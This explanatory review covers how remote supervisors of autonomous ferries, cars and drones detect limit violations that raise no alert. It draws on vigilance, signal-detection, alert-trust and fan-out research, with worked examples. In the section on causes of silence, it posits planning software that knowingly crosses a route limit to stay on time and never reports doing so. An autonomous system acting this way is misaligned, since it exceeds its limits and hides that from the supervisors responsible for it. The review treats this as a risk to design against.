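# Human supervision of remotely operated autonomous systems that break their limits without warning

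## What remote supervisors do and what makes a violation silent

Many autonomous cars, ships, drones and robots have a remote supervisor, a person who oversees one or more of them from elsewhere, usually a control room. The supervisor can intervene by changing what a vehicle does or by calling another person to do so. Companies and researchers also use the names remote operator, teleoperator and remote assistant for all or part of this job. Each vehicle must stay within mission limits, such as a route corridor, a top speed, an area, a kind of weather or a list of permitted actions. When a vehicle breaks a limit, its software may alert the supervisor. Sometimes it does not, and the supervisor has to notice the violation unaided.

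Ferries already come close to this arrangement. MF Estelle, an autonomous passenger ferry, entered service in Stockholm in 2023 with a deck officer on board to take over if needed. New Atlas has since reported a trial of supervision from Trondheim, about 600 kilometres away, where staff have a copy of the ferry's bridge and extra screens showing camera views all around the vessel. *Challenges and opportunities in remote operations of automated passenger ferries*, a study of a control centre for Estelle, gives the commercial reason, which is that a few people ashore could manage several vessels at lower cost.

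Suppose a ferry of this kind is crossing a harbour with no crew. It must stay inside a corridor, a breakwater stands 30 metres beyond the corridor's edge, and a current is pushing the ferry sideways at half a metre per second. When the ferry crosses the edge, an alarm sounds and the supervisor's screen shows "outside corridor". The supervisor looks at the cameras, sees the breakwater and orders the ferry to hold its position. This is a signalled violation, in which the vehicle exceeds a mission limit, or is about to, and the supervisor gets an alert. In a silent violation, the ferry drifts over the same edge but no alarm sounds. The screens show water and the far shore, much as they did a minute earlier, and the supervisor has three other ferries to look at.

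A runtime monitor is software that compares a vehicle's behaviour with its limits during operation and can raise an alert or trigger a fallback, such as a stop. Engineers call a failure to alert on a real violation a missed alert. A false alert is one raised when there is no violation.

### The work of a control centre

Holding position is one of many orders a supervisor can give. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) uses the common division of the work into remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving. Most descriptions of control centres add fleet management. Remote monitoring means checking a vehicle's status, surroundings and interior without changing how it moves. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or permission while the vehicle keeps driving itself, such as by naming an object the software cannot classify or approving a manoeuvre it has proposed.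 A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. Fleet management covers dispatch, rerouting, timetables, charging, passengers' calls, emergencies and sorting vehicles' requests for help.

Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, distinguish assistance from driving by where the person's input enters as the driving software senses, plans and acts. The person is assisting if the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The distinction doesn't depend on the supervisor's equipment. A supervisor might turn a steering wheel to show that a dark patch on the road is a shadow, which would still be assistance because the car would treat the input as information and choose its own path.

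*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) separates staff roles as well as tasks. A fleet manager watches many vehicles and makes no safety-critical driving decisions. A remote operator deals with one vehicle at a time, because understanding its situation takes too much attention to combine with watching a fleet. (The paper uses "remote intervention" more narrowly than usual, only for short commands such as a safe stop or a release to drive on.) The desired state of a vehicle is "unmonitored automated driving", in which only the fleet manager watches it. Close monitoring resumes if the vehicle requests it or the fleet manager notices something odd.

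If a violation is silent, only the fleet manager is left to notice it. Shi and colleagues also hold that nobody needs to monitor a vehicle while it stays within the conditions it was designed for. They do not count monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because people monitor well only when they know specifically what to look for. This psychological claim is reasonable, but it poses a problem for silent violations, because no one can give the supervisor a complete list of what the software will fail to report.

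### Limits, and healthy vehicles that break them

An autonomous system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work safely. The ODD may be limited to certain types of road, waves below a certain height, or daylight. Other mission limits don't depend on what the technology can handle. For example, the water outside the ferry's corridor may be no harder to navigate than the water inside, so the ferry can leave its corridor while staying within its ODD. Fog can also put the ferry outside its ODD while it is still in the corridor.

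IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code that the UN's shipping agency adopted in 2026, has the fullest set of definitions for ships. It covers cargo ships, not passenger ferries, but its vocabulary fits both. Each system on board has its own ODD, while the ship has an operational envelope. Lloyd's Register describes this envelope as the ODD extended by the ship's system configurations, its changes of state and the division of tasks between people and automation. If a system leaves its ODD while the ship stays inside its envelope, IMO calls this a degraded state. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a predefined fallback state. A ship that is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state is in an "unsafe state", which can result from faults and failures or from exceeding the ship's capabilities.

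So a ship can be in danger even when every component works. Tuesday's ferry may have working thrusters and an accurate position but face a current stronger than anyone planned for. Diagnostics that check for broken parts would find none. A malfunction can also occur without a violation, as when a pump fails but the ferry stays inside its corridor.

This distinction affects how far the evidence applies, because many experiments study silent failures. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, use the term for automation that fails without any explicit alert to the driver, whether it has malfunctioned, reached a limitation it cannot detect or misclassified something on the road. Such a failure does not always break a mission limit, and when it does, the violation can come later. In their simulator, a steering error makes the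 car drift, and the car may take some seconds to reach the edge of the road. A driver who corrects the drift in that time prevents a violation. Tuesday's supervisor had no such early sign from a fault, so results on failures apply only partly to cases like that one.

### Four causes of silence

The simplest cause of a silent violation is that nobody encoded the limit. Suppose the harbour authority issues a notice closing half the crossing for a regatta, but the ferry company does not update the route file. The runtime monitor then has no record of the closure to check the ferry's position against. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) gives a road example in which connected cars may take the light traffic on a closed road as a sign that it is the fastest route, unless a person tells the fleet about the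 closure. Some limits are also hard to write down. For example, a driver may edge forward through a crowd that blocks the road, but knows not to do so when the crowd has gathered around a casualty.

The monitor may have the right limit but wrong information about the situation. If the ferry's position estimate is 20 metres off, the software can place the ferry well inside the corridor when it is outside. Mole and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to sense one boundary of its lane and follows some other marking, so that it may be well centred by its own measurements. Software can also miss a speed limit. Mutzenich and colleagues cite a British trial in which the software had less than an 80% chance of detecting some road signs, mostly because of their position or angle, or because plants or street furniture hid them.

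In other cases the monitor raises an alert, but the supervisor never receives or notices it. The data link may fail to deliver it. Tunnels and trees interrupt mobile coverage, and Mutzenich and colleagues put the share of the UK without 4G at 9% in 2021. At sea, IMO requires ships and control centres to rank their data in advance, so that urgent messages get through when capacity falls, and to show supervisors the state of the connection. The supervisor can also miss an alert that does arrive. Mole and colleagues point out that a purely visual warning becomes a silent failure when the icon lies outside the driver's field of view. A supervisor with several screens may easily be looking at a different one. Kasimatis writes in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that safety depends on the ship, the control centre, the link and the people together.

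Lastly, the system may act against a limit and not report it. The ferry's planning software could have the corridor in memory, an accurate position and a good connection, and still steer across the line, because its designers gave more weight to arriving on time and never made it report that choice. Little research on remote operation covers this cause. Wolf and colleagues come nearest when they let the fleet manager request a closer look at "unexpected behavior" that the vehicle has not reported, but they do not examine what causes it.

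The four causes need different remedies. A second position sensor helps against misreading but not against a missing route file, and a regular test signal exposes a dead link but not a planner that ignores its limits. The natural defence against such a planner is a monitor that shares no software with it. IMO requires overrides to be independent of the systems they control, and the same reasoning seems to apply to monitors. To the supervisor, though, all four causes look the same as a ferry on course.

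### Situation awareness at a distance

The supervisor needs situation awareness to catch Tuesday's drift. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it as having three levels: perceiving what is happening around the vehicle, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Here, the supervisor must see that the breakwater has grown larger in the left-hand camera, understand that the ferry has left its corridor, and foresee that it will hit the breakwater within a minute.

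People on board get much of this without trying. A review by Mutzenich and colleagues, which draws heavily on neighbouring fields, lists what remote supervisors lack. They cannot feel motion, so they don't notice the hull begin to slide sideways and can't judge speed from the push of acceleration. Sound reaches them in poor quality, if at all, and competes with the noise of the control room. A camera picture gives fewer depth cues than a direct view. Pictures and commands also arrive late, and the review cites a telecoms company's figure of 50 milliseconds as the point at which an image is too old for useful interaction. How much that delay matters depends on the task. In 50 milliseconds the drifting ferry moves two and a half centimetres, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 centimetres, which matters to someone steering it remotely.

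Losing a direct view can cause stranger errors. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, one team's operator turned the robot's camera to look at something and forgot to turn it back. The operator then drove the robot into the crowd, believing that the camera faced forward when it was pointing 90 degrees to the left. A person riding on the machine could hardly have made that mistake. Remote supervisors do have some advantages, such as cameras on every side, sensors that outperform the eye and data from the rest of the fleet, but each extra display gives them more to read.

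Distance also makes it easier for a supervisor to be out of the loop. Human-factors researchers say this of people who are slow to take back control when automation fails because the automation had been doing the work for them. A driver in an automated car has at least been sitting in the traffic, whereas Mutzenich and colleagues expect that a remote supervisor will "drop in" on a scene with no earlier exposure to it and have to build awareness from nothing.

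Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, conclude that nobody should spend hours watching a single ship on which nothing happens. The automation should alert people when it needs them and leave them free otherwise. This is sensible because people's attention declines badly over long watches, but it depends entirely on the alert. The more closely a control centre follows this advice, the fewer people will be watching when a violation triggers no alert.

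### Notice, understand, decide, act

To correct a violation, a supervisor has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act. These steps roughly follow the four-stage account of human information processing that Shi and colleagues take from the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and others. All four must fit into the time budget, which runs from the start of the violation to the last moment when an intervention can still prevent harm.

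Mole and colleagues argue that reaction time alone is a poor guide to safety, because a two-second response may be fast enough on a straight road but too slow on a bend. They measure the time left before the car would cross the edge of its lane if the driver did nothing. The time left at takeover is the time available when the failure began, minus the driver's reaction time.

Rødseth and Wennersberg give a design rule for ships. Let *T*<sub>MR</sub> be the longest time a person needs to become aware of the situation and take control safely, and *T*<sub>DL</sub> the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will need no help. Automation may be in sole control only while *T*<sub>DL</sub> > *T*<sub>MR</sub>. If the crew is asleep and needs 20 minutes, the automation must be able to predict more than 20 minutes ahead. The rule assumes that the automation detects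 the approaching problem and that its alert arrives, so it does not protect against any of the four causes of silence.

*T*<sub>MR</sub> for someone ashore remains uncertain. Rødseth and Wennersberg think it "very likely" to be under a minute, based partly on a study of car drivers that they take to suggest seven seconds may be enough. Mutzenich and colleagues interpret the same study less optimistically, noting that people who watched videos of traffic needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the positions of the cars, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. They also cite field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on rough ground, where remote operators took about 29 seconds to gain situation awareness when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, and 162 seconds on average when it requested help but could not identify the cause. An estimate of under a minute therefore looks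 safe only when the alert states what went wrong.

At half a metre per second, the ferry reaches the breakwater 60 seconds after leaving the corridor. If it needs the last 5 metres to stop its drift, the supervisor's command must arrive within 50 seconds. Monday's alarm showed the cause, and if understanding took 29 seconds, as it did with the land vehicles, the supervisor would have 21 seconds to decide and act. An alarm set to sound 10 metres inside the edge would add another 20 seconds. On Tuesday the supervisor must also notice the crossing within the same 50 seconds. A supervisor who first looks at the ferry 30 seconds after it has crossed has 20 seconds left to understand, decide and act, and the screen doesn't show the cause.

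## Models of how a person notices a violation and responds to alerts

The supervisor of the silently drifting ferry can fail by looking at another screen until it is too late, or by looking straight at the ferry's camera picture and seeing nothing wrong. Simple mathematical models exist for both failures. They are worth working through before the experiments because they show how much can go wrong even with a supervisor who never gets tired or bored.

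### Recognising a violation at a glance

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study the limits of the senses, and *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) briefly explains it. Each glance at the screen gives the supervisor some evidence that the ferry has left its corridor, such as how far the breakwater seems to have shifted across the picture. This evidence is noisy because a swaying camera can make a ferry on course look adrift, and glare can hide a real drift. The strength of the evidence therefore varies from glance to glance, both when the ferry is within its corridor and when it has left. The theory represents these two spreads as overlapping bell curves on one scale.

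The supervisor acts when the evidence for a violation passes a response threshold. Acting on a real violation is a hit, and failing to act on one is a miss. Treating an ordinary scene as a violation is a false alarm (an error by the person, not a false alert from the monitor), and leaving an ordinary scene alone is a correct rejection. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance in standard deviations between the centres of the evidence curves for ordinary scenes and violations. A sharper picture or better training can raise it. The threshold depends on how willing the person is to act, and it can change while sensitivity stays the same.

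If *d*′ is 2 and the threshold lies midway between the curves, the supervisor catches 84% of violations and raises a false alarm on 16% of ordinary glances. If a few embarrassing false alarms lead the supervisor to raise the threshold by one standard deviation, hits fall to 50% and false alarms to 2%. If the threshold instead stays where it was and fog halves the sensitivity, hits also fall to 50%, but false alarms stay at 16%. Detection counts alone therefore can't distinguish a supervisor who has become more cautious about raising alarms from one who can't see as well, a problem Skinner and Giesbrecht find in much of the research on attention. The difference matters in a control room because a manager can persuade a supervisor to lower the threshold but can't restore sensitivity lost to fog that way.

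The best threshold depends on how common violations are and what each error costs. If *p* is the share of glances that fall on a violation, a supervisor who wants to minimise expected cost should act once the evidence is at least β times as likely under a violation as under normal running, where

β = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If violations occur once per 100 vehicle-hours and last a minute each, one glance in 6,000 falls on a violation. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, β is about 6. With a sensitivity of 2, an ideally rational supervisor misses the violation on 46% of the glances that fall on one, and raises a false alarm on 3% of ordinary glances. At ten glances a minute, that makes 17 false alarms an hour, too many for a control centre to tolerate. A real supervisor would have to look for longer before acting, or accept more misses.

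### Waiting for the next look

All this assumes that the supervisor is looking at the right screen. Let a supervisor view *N* screens in strict rotation for *d* seconds each (this *d* has nothing to do with *d*′), and let a violation begin at a random moment. There is a 1 in *N* chance that it begins on the screen already in view, and then there is no wait. Otherwise the wait is equally likely to be anything from zero to (*N* − 1)*d* seconds, with an average of half that. Multiplying the average by the chance of having to wait at all gives a mean of

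(*N* − 1)²*d* / (2*N*).

With six seconds per screen, the mean wait is 9.6 seconds for five vehicles and 21.3 seconds for nine. Long waits matter more than the mean. If the ferry supervisor needs 29 of the 50 available seconds to understand the situation, a 20-second wait leaves only one second to decide and act. The wait exceeds 20 seconds in 13% of cases with five vehicles (4 seconds of each 30-second round) and in 52% of cases with nine (28 seconds of each 54-second round).

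The calculation rests on the optimistic assumptions that the supervisor scans the screens in a fixed order and that a violation is obvious at a glance. If the supervisor instead picks the next screen at random from the others, the mean wait for five vehicles rises to 16.8 seconds, and 31% of waits exceed 20 seconds. For nine vehicles, the mean becomes 40 seconds. If the supervisor keeps to the fixed order but recognises the violation on only half of all looks, each miss adds another full round, and the mean for five vehicles rises from 9.6 to about 39 seconds. Experienced supervisors will also look more often at vehicles near known hazards, which shortens the wait for those vehicles but lengthens it for the rest, including any near a hazard the supervisor doesn't know about, such as the half-closed harbour crossing. Any request for help from another vehicle also stops the round, even if no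 other requests are queued.

Eye-tracking data suggest that busy people are slower than the formula predicts. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), student pilots flew a simulated drone while searching the ground for targets and watching system gauges. When a gauge went wrong while an unaided pilot was inspecting a target, the pilot took an average of 19 seconds to first look at the gauges. These pilots had only one drone and four display areas to watch.

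### Long watches and rare targets

Neither model allows for the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's performance as a watch goes on. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of it in 1948, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. In Mackworth's best-known task, people watched a pointer step round a clock-like dial and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as time went on, and the decline was clear after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

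Researchers have long disagreed about whether people detect fewer signals late in a watch because they set a stricter threshold for reporting one or because they become less sensitive to them. In 1963 one team attributed the decline to a stricter threshold and another attributed it to lost sensitivity. When John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, summed up the evidence in the 1970s, studies had consistently found a stricter threshold, and statistically significant drops in sensitivity were about 20%. A 1995 meta-analysis shifted opinion toward lost sensitivity. It pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found an average effect size of 0.71 for the loss of sensitivity between the first and last parts of a watch.

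Klein and Feltmate describe a challenge from Thomson and colleagues, who argued that much of this loss of sensitivity may be an illusion. If people raise almost no false alarms at the start of a watch, the false alarm rate can hardly fall further. A stricter threshold then looks the same in the data as lost sensitivity, with fewer hits and an unchanged false alarm rate. In their experiment, people had to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, and these lures caused more errors. When the team analysed only the targets and the lures, the threshold still rose during the task, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Other researchers have disputed both the reasoning and the method, and Klein and Feltmate think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss in every kind of watch.

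A more ordinary possibility is that people glance away, daydream or doze. A later reanalysis of a large data set found evidence of these lapses rather than of lost sensitivity. Larger screens would do little to help a supervisor who isn't looking at them. But for a control centre, lapses and stricter thresholds are in some ways less worrying than lost sensitivity, because breaks and feedback might help with both.

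A ferry outside its corridor differs from most laboratory targets in one important respect, because it stays outside. Mackworth's double steps were gone in a moment. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the early studies that detections do not decline at all when the signal stays in view. A tired supervisor will therefore probably notice the ferry eventually. But response times also lengthen over a watch, as one early experiment found over 40 to 50 minutes, and a supervisor with 50 seconds can't afford to notice eventually. (One experiment with remote ship supervisors used 30-minute watches, which is short beside the two hours of some classic studies.)

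People also miss more signals when signals are rare. Critical signals typically make up 2% to 5% of the events in laboratory studies, according to Grier and colleagues (2003), and the share may be lower in real work. It can be far lower, since a signal that appears in one glance in 6,000 is 120 times rarer than the bottom of that range. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate discuss, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger, which happened on between 2% and 36% of trials. Both hits and false alarms rose as targets became more common, which suggests that people need stronger evidence to report a target when targets are rare.

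This may also explain part of the vigilance decrement. On one account, watchers begin by overestimating how often targets occur, then gradually respond less often until they match the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this account. In remote supervision, the true rate is so close to zero that a supervisor who matched it would hardly ever respond.

Researchers disagree about whether long periods of monitoring are exhausting or merely dull. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* sets out theories of resource depletion, which treat a long watch as stressful and demanding. Rival theories emphasise mindlessness and mind-wandering. Giving control centre supervisors other duties during quiet hours would drain them further if the depletion theories are right, but might keep them alert if the rival theories are. Klein and Feltmate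 expect several mechanisms to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task.

### Whether laboratories exaggerate the decline

Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, questions whether the decline in detection is a natural feature of attention. Hancock calls it "iatrogenic", a medical word for harm caused by treatment, and argues that researchers make people monitor something, detection falls, and the researchers then mistake a response to enforced monitoring for a limit on human capacity. Klein and Feltmate, who defend the field, concede that many of its tasks are unrealistic. To measure sensitivity reliably, experimenters have provoked extra false alarms or required a confidence rating after every response, neither of which is done in real watchkeeping.

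The closest evidence from working life is *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, a review of 12 studies from the military, healthcare, nuclear operations, air traffic control and lifeguarding. Performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes across these settings, often with large effects, and expertise affected how well people performed. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. It shows that the decline extends well beyond tasks with clock pointers and discs, but provides much less evidence about people doing their actual jobs.

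Hancock's objection seems less reassuring for remote supervision than for most other work, because a person paid to watch quiet screens for eight hours is under enforced monitoring. If enforced monitoring causes the decline in performance, the decline should appear in the control room too. Its size is harder to predict from laboratory results, because supervisors take calls, talk to colleagues and get up for coffee, and Mackworth found that such interruptions restore performance. The laboratory figures probably apply mainly to the dullest hours of a shift.

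### Adding a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is a second detector with its own sensitivity and threshold. Its designers set the threshold in advance, and a lower one produces fewer missed violations but more false alerts. Wickens and colleagues observe that designers generally choose a low threshold and accept many more false alerts than misses. This is understandable, since designers may have to justify a missed violation to an inquiry.

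Suppose violations occur once per 100 vehicle-hours, and the monitor detects 95% of them and gives one false alert per 10 vehicle-hours. A supervisor with five vehicles accumulates 2,000 vehicle-hours in 50 eight-hour shifts. Over that period, the monitor detects 19 of the 20 violations and gives 200 false alerts, so only 19 of the 219 alerts, or about 9%, are true. The supervisor hears four or five alerts per shift, but a true one only every two or three shifts. About once in 400 hours of work, a violation occurs without an alert.

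When violations are this rare, the share of alerts that are true depends almost entirely on the false alert rate. A monitor that caught every violation would barely change that share, since 20 true alerts out of 220 is still 9%. Halving the false alerts instead would raise it to 16%. For half of all alerts to be true, the false alert rate would have to fall from one per 10 vehicle-hours to about one per 105.

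The monitor also changes when the supervisor should intervene. If errors have the same consequences as before, an alert with a 9% chance of being true nearly always justifies an intervention as minor as holding position for a minute. Without an alert, the supervisor should require much stronger evidence. Violations that the monitor misses, if each lasts a minute, occupy one vehicle-minute in 120,000, so β rises from 6 to about 120. An ideally rational supervisor's chance of recognising such a violation at a glance therefore drops from 54% to 8%.

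Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore be a mistake. A monitor that misses 5% of violations and a supervisor who misses half would jointly miss 2.5% only if their errors were independent and the supervisor kept watching as closely as they would without the monitor. Their errors also often share a cause. For example, a wrong position estimate that keeps the monitor from raising an alert also misplaces the ferry on the supervisor's map, so the supervisor can detect the error only from the camera.

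### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Human-factors researchers distinguish between compliance with a monitor and reliance on it. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to take the action that an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from action while there is no alert. A reliant supervisor takes the absence of an alert as proof that all is well. In principle the two should be independent, because compliance should depend on how many alerts are true, and reliance on how rarely the monitor misses a violation.

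Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student kept a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a gauge made hard to read, and pressed a key whenever its value left a safe range. The gauge failed on 40 of the 80 test trials. One group had no aid, and a second had a voice alert that was always right. The third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alert never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

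Wickens and colleagues had compared the same four kinds of aid in their drone simulation with 39 student pilots, but the aids' errors were much milder. Over ten gauge failures, the aid prone to false alerts gave three false alerts and missed one failure, while the aid prone to misses missed three failures and gave one false alert.

| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alert-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
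|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues: sensitivity (*d*′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Dixon and colleagues: response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Wickens and colleagues: failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Wickens and colleagues: response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Wickens and colleagues: delay before first look at gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
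| Wickens and colleagues: share of viewing time on gauges when not busy | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

Busy pilots with either imperfect aid detected far fewer failures than those with no aid. The percentages are rough because each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot had ten failures. When the pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure, and pilots with any aid did so faster.

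The delays show that false alerts reduced compliance. Pilots who had heard false alerts took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, hardly better than the 19 seconds for pilots who had no alerts. They then spent about 7.5 seconds longer than the perfect-aid group checking the gauges before responding. Dixon and colleagues' students behaved similarly, agreeing with 93% of true alerts but taking 1.69 seconds to do so, against 0.41 seconds for the group with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. This caution helped in part, since they agreed with only 35% of the false alerts.

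Misses reduced pilots' reliance on the aid, as the theory predicts. Pilots with the miss-prone aid spent more than three times as much of their viewing time on the gauges as pilots with the perfect aid. Most of that extra time came from the search for ground targets. When their alert did sound, they looked as promptly as the other pilots.

False alerts also reduced reliance, which the theory does not predict. A user whose aid never misses has no reason to check the gauge when the aid is silent, yet Dixon and colleagues found that students whose aid was prone to false alerts tracked the ball worse than the perfect-aid group, even on trials with no failure and no alert. (The paper's text and its printed average tracking errors contradict each other on whether the unaided or perfect-aid group did better, but both did much better than the groups with imperfect aids.) The team suggests that false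 alerts are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system, and concludes that they do more harm than misses. In some other experiments, misses have also slightly lowered compliance, so reliance and compliance are probably not fully separable.

That conclusion alone is a weak basis for designing a ferry's monitor. The false-alert-prone aid in the students' experiment was right on 56% of its alerts, compared with 9% in the worked example, so compliance in a control room could be much worse. The miss-prone aid failed often enough to remind the students to keep checking, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. A supervisor who meets one silent violation in 50 shifts would not get those reminders. Missing a gauge reading in the experiment also had no serious consequences. A driving-simulator study with 48 people, *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*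 (2020), came closer to real stakes. Drivers whose automatic braking tended to miss hazards were more vigilant, and coped better with a potentially fatal failure, than drivers with a more sensitive system. With greater automation, drivers did worse whichever way the system erred.

### Complacency

Researchers call it complacency when people check automation too little and miss its failures as a result. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and on automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid even when it is wrong. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They explain both complacency and automation bias mainly by where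 people direct their attention. This fits the eye-tracking results, in which pilots with a perfect aid spent 5.7% of their viewing time on the gauges because looking elsewhere was more useful.

It is debatable whether rarely checking a quiet vehicle is a fault. In the worked example, only one in every 120,000 one-minute checks on such a vehicle would find anything, and a supervisor who made them all would have no time to respond to requests for help from other vehicles. Showing that a supervisor is complacent requires a standard for how often they should have checked, which depends on how much harm a missed violation would cause and what else they had to do. A supervisor who checks at a defensible rate can still be looking elsewhere when the ferry hits the breakwater.

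The conditions that Parasuraman and Manzey identify are also present in an ordinary control centre, where supervisors must respond to requests from some vehicles while monitoring others that send none. Telling supervisors to concentrate is unlikely to help much, since urging Mackworth's watchers to do so had little effect. Feedback did help them, but a supervisor who misses a silent violation may never learn of it if it causes no harm.

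## Models of how many vehicles a supervisor can cover and who should cover them

A supervisor with fewer vehicles can look at each one more often, but a control centre saves money only if each supervisor has several. Researchers call the number of vehicles one person can handle at once fan-out, and the usual formula for it comes from work on ground robots. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. While one vehicle runs unattended, the supervisor has time for NT/IT others, so

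fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If a ferry can run alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, the fan-out, or the number of ferries one supervisor can cover, is 10. This is an upper limit because it assumes that identical ferries need help in perfect rotation and that the supervisor works every minute of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the supervisor's workload to 70% would reduce the number to seven ferries.

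### Time lost before anyone notices

Cummings and Mitchell's own contribution was to add waiting. A vehicle in trouble may wait in a queue while the supervisor helps another one. It may also wait because the supervisor hasn't realised that it needs attention, which they put down to a loss of situation awareness. (A third wait, while the supervisor works out a solution and sends it, is already part of the interaction time.) With WT for the queueing and unnoticed waits together, the formula becomes

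fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If the ferries wait three minutes on average, fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in an experiment with 12 people, nine of them military officers or officer cadets. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four planning displays, which ranged from a table of text to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. In the busier session, accounting for the measured waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others.

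Most of the waiting time passed before anyone noticed the problem. Waits averaged 264 seconds for unnoticed problems, 82 for interaction and 35 for queues, apparently as totals per session. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an earlier report on the same experiment, attributes 63% of all waiting in the calmer session and 72% in the busier one to unnoticed problems. Queues made up only 5% and 11%, so adding staff to shorten them would have removed little of the delay.

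These figures measure silent violations only indirectly. The team counted a wait as unnoticed if the person was working on neither that drone nor another, so the count also includes overlooked messages and forgotten tasks. The percentages are rough because only three people used each display, and the waits might be quite different with eight drones instead of four. The revised formula also, oddly, counts an unnoticed wait as time that occupied the supervisor, who by definition was doing nothing. The lower fan-out is therefore better understood as the number of vehicles that would get acceptable service than as the number that would fill a person's time.

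The display that did worst highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. People became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones already in trouble.

Mitchell and colleagues also distinguish sudden failure from slow decline, such as when a slightly miscalibrated gyroscope takes a robot steadily further off course. They expect slow decline to be much harder to correct because the change may be too gradual to notice. Tuesday's drifting ferry is an example of slow decline. Its neglect time ended when it crossed the edge of the corridor, as Monday's did, but there was no alarm to limit the wait that followed.

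*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) splits neglect time into the time a robot can really run alone and the time a person thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new model implies that real fan-out falls further below the ceiling as the two times diverge. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) found the new model more accurate in three experiments. Perkins also found that one person can handle more robots by commanding them in groups, but sees and directs each one less well. The split matters for silent violations because, without an alert, supervisors decide when to look largely by their own estimate of how long the vehicle can run alone. If a strong current cuts a ferry's safe time alone to 10 minutes and the supervisor still believes it is 27, the next check may come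 17 minutes late.

### Sharing supervisors between vehicles

Fan-out describes dedicated assignment, in which each vehicle has a named supervisor. The alternative is pooling, where a team shares all the vehicles and whoever is free takes the next request. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) describe in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* how their research shifted from how many drones one person can control to how to distribute missions across a team.

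Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, model a pooled team that supervises autonomous cars as they merge onto a highway. A merging car can't wait, so one that finds every supervisor busy goes unsupervised. Their theorem assumes that cars needing supervision arrive at random moments, independently of one another and at a steady average rate, and that the time a supervisor spends on each follows an exponential distribution. Let the load *A* be the arrival rate multiplied by the average time per car. With *k* supervisors, the fraction of cars that find nobody free is

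*P*<sub>k</sub> = (*A*<sup>k</sup> / *k*!) / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*<sup>k</sup>/*k*!).

Telephone engineers know this as the Erlang loss formula. Hickert and colleagues worry that exponential times are unrealistic because few tasks take almost no time, but the loss depends only on the average time, which is a standard result.

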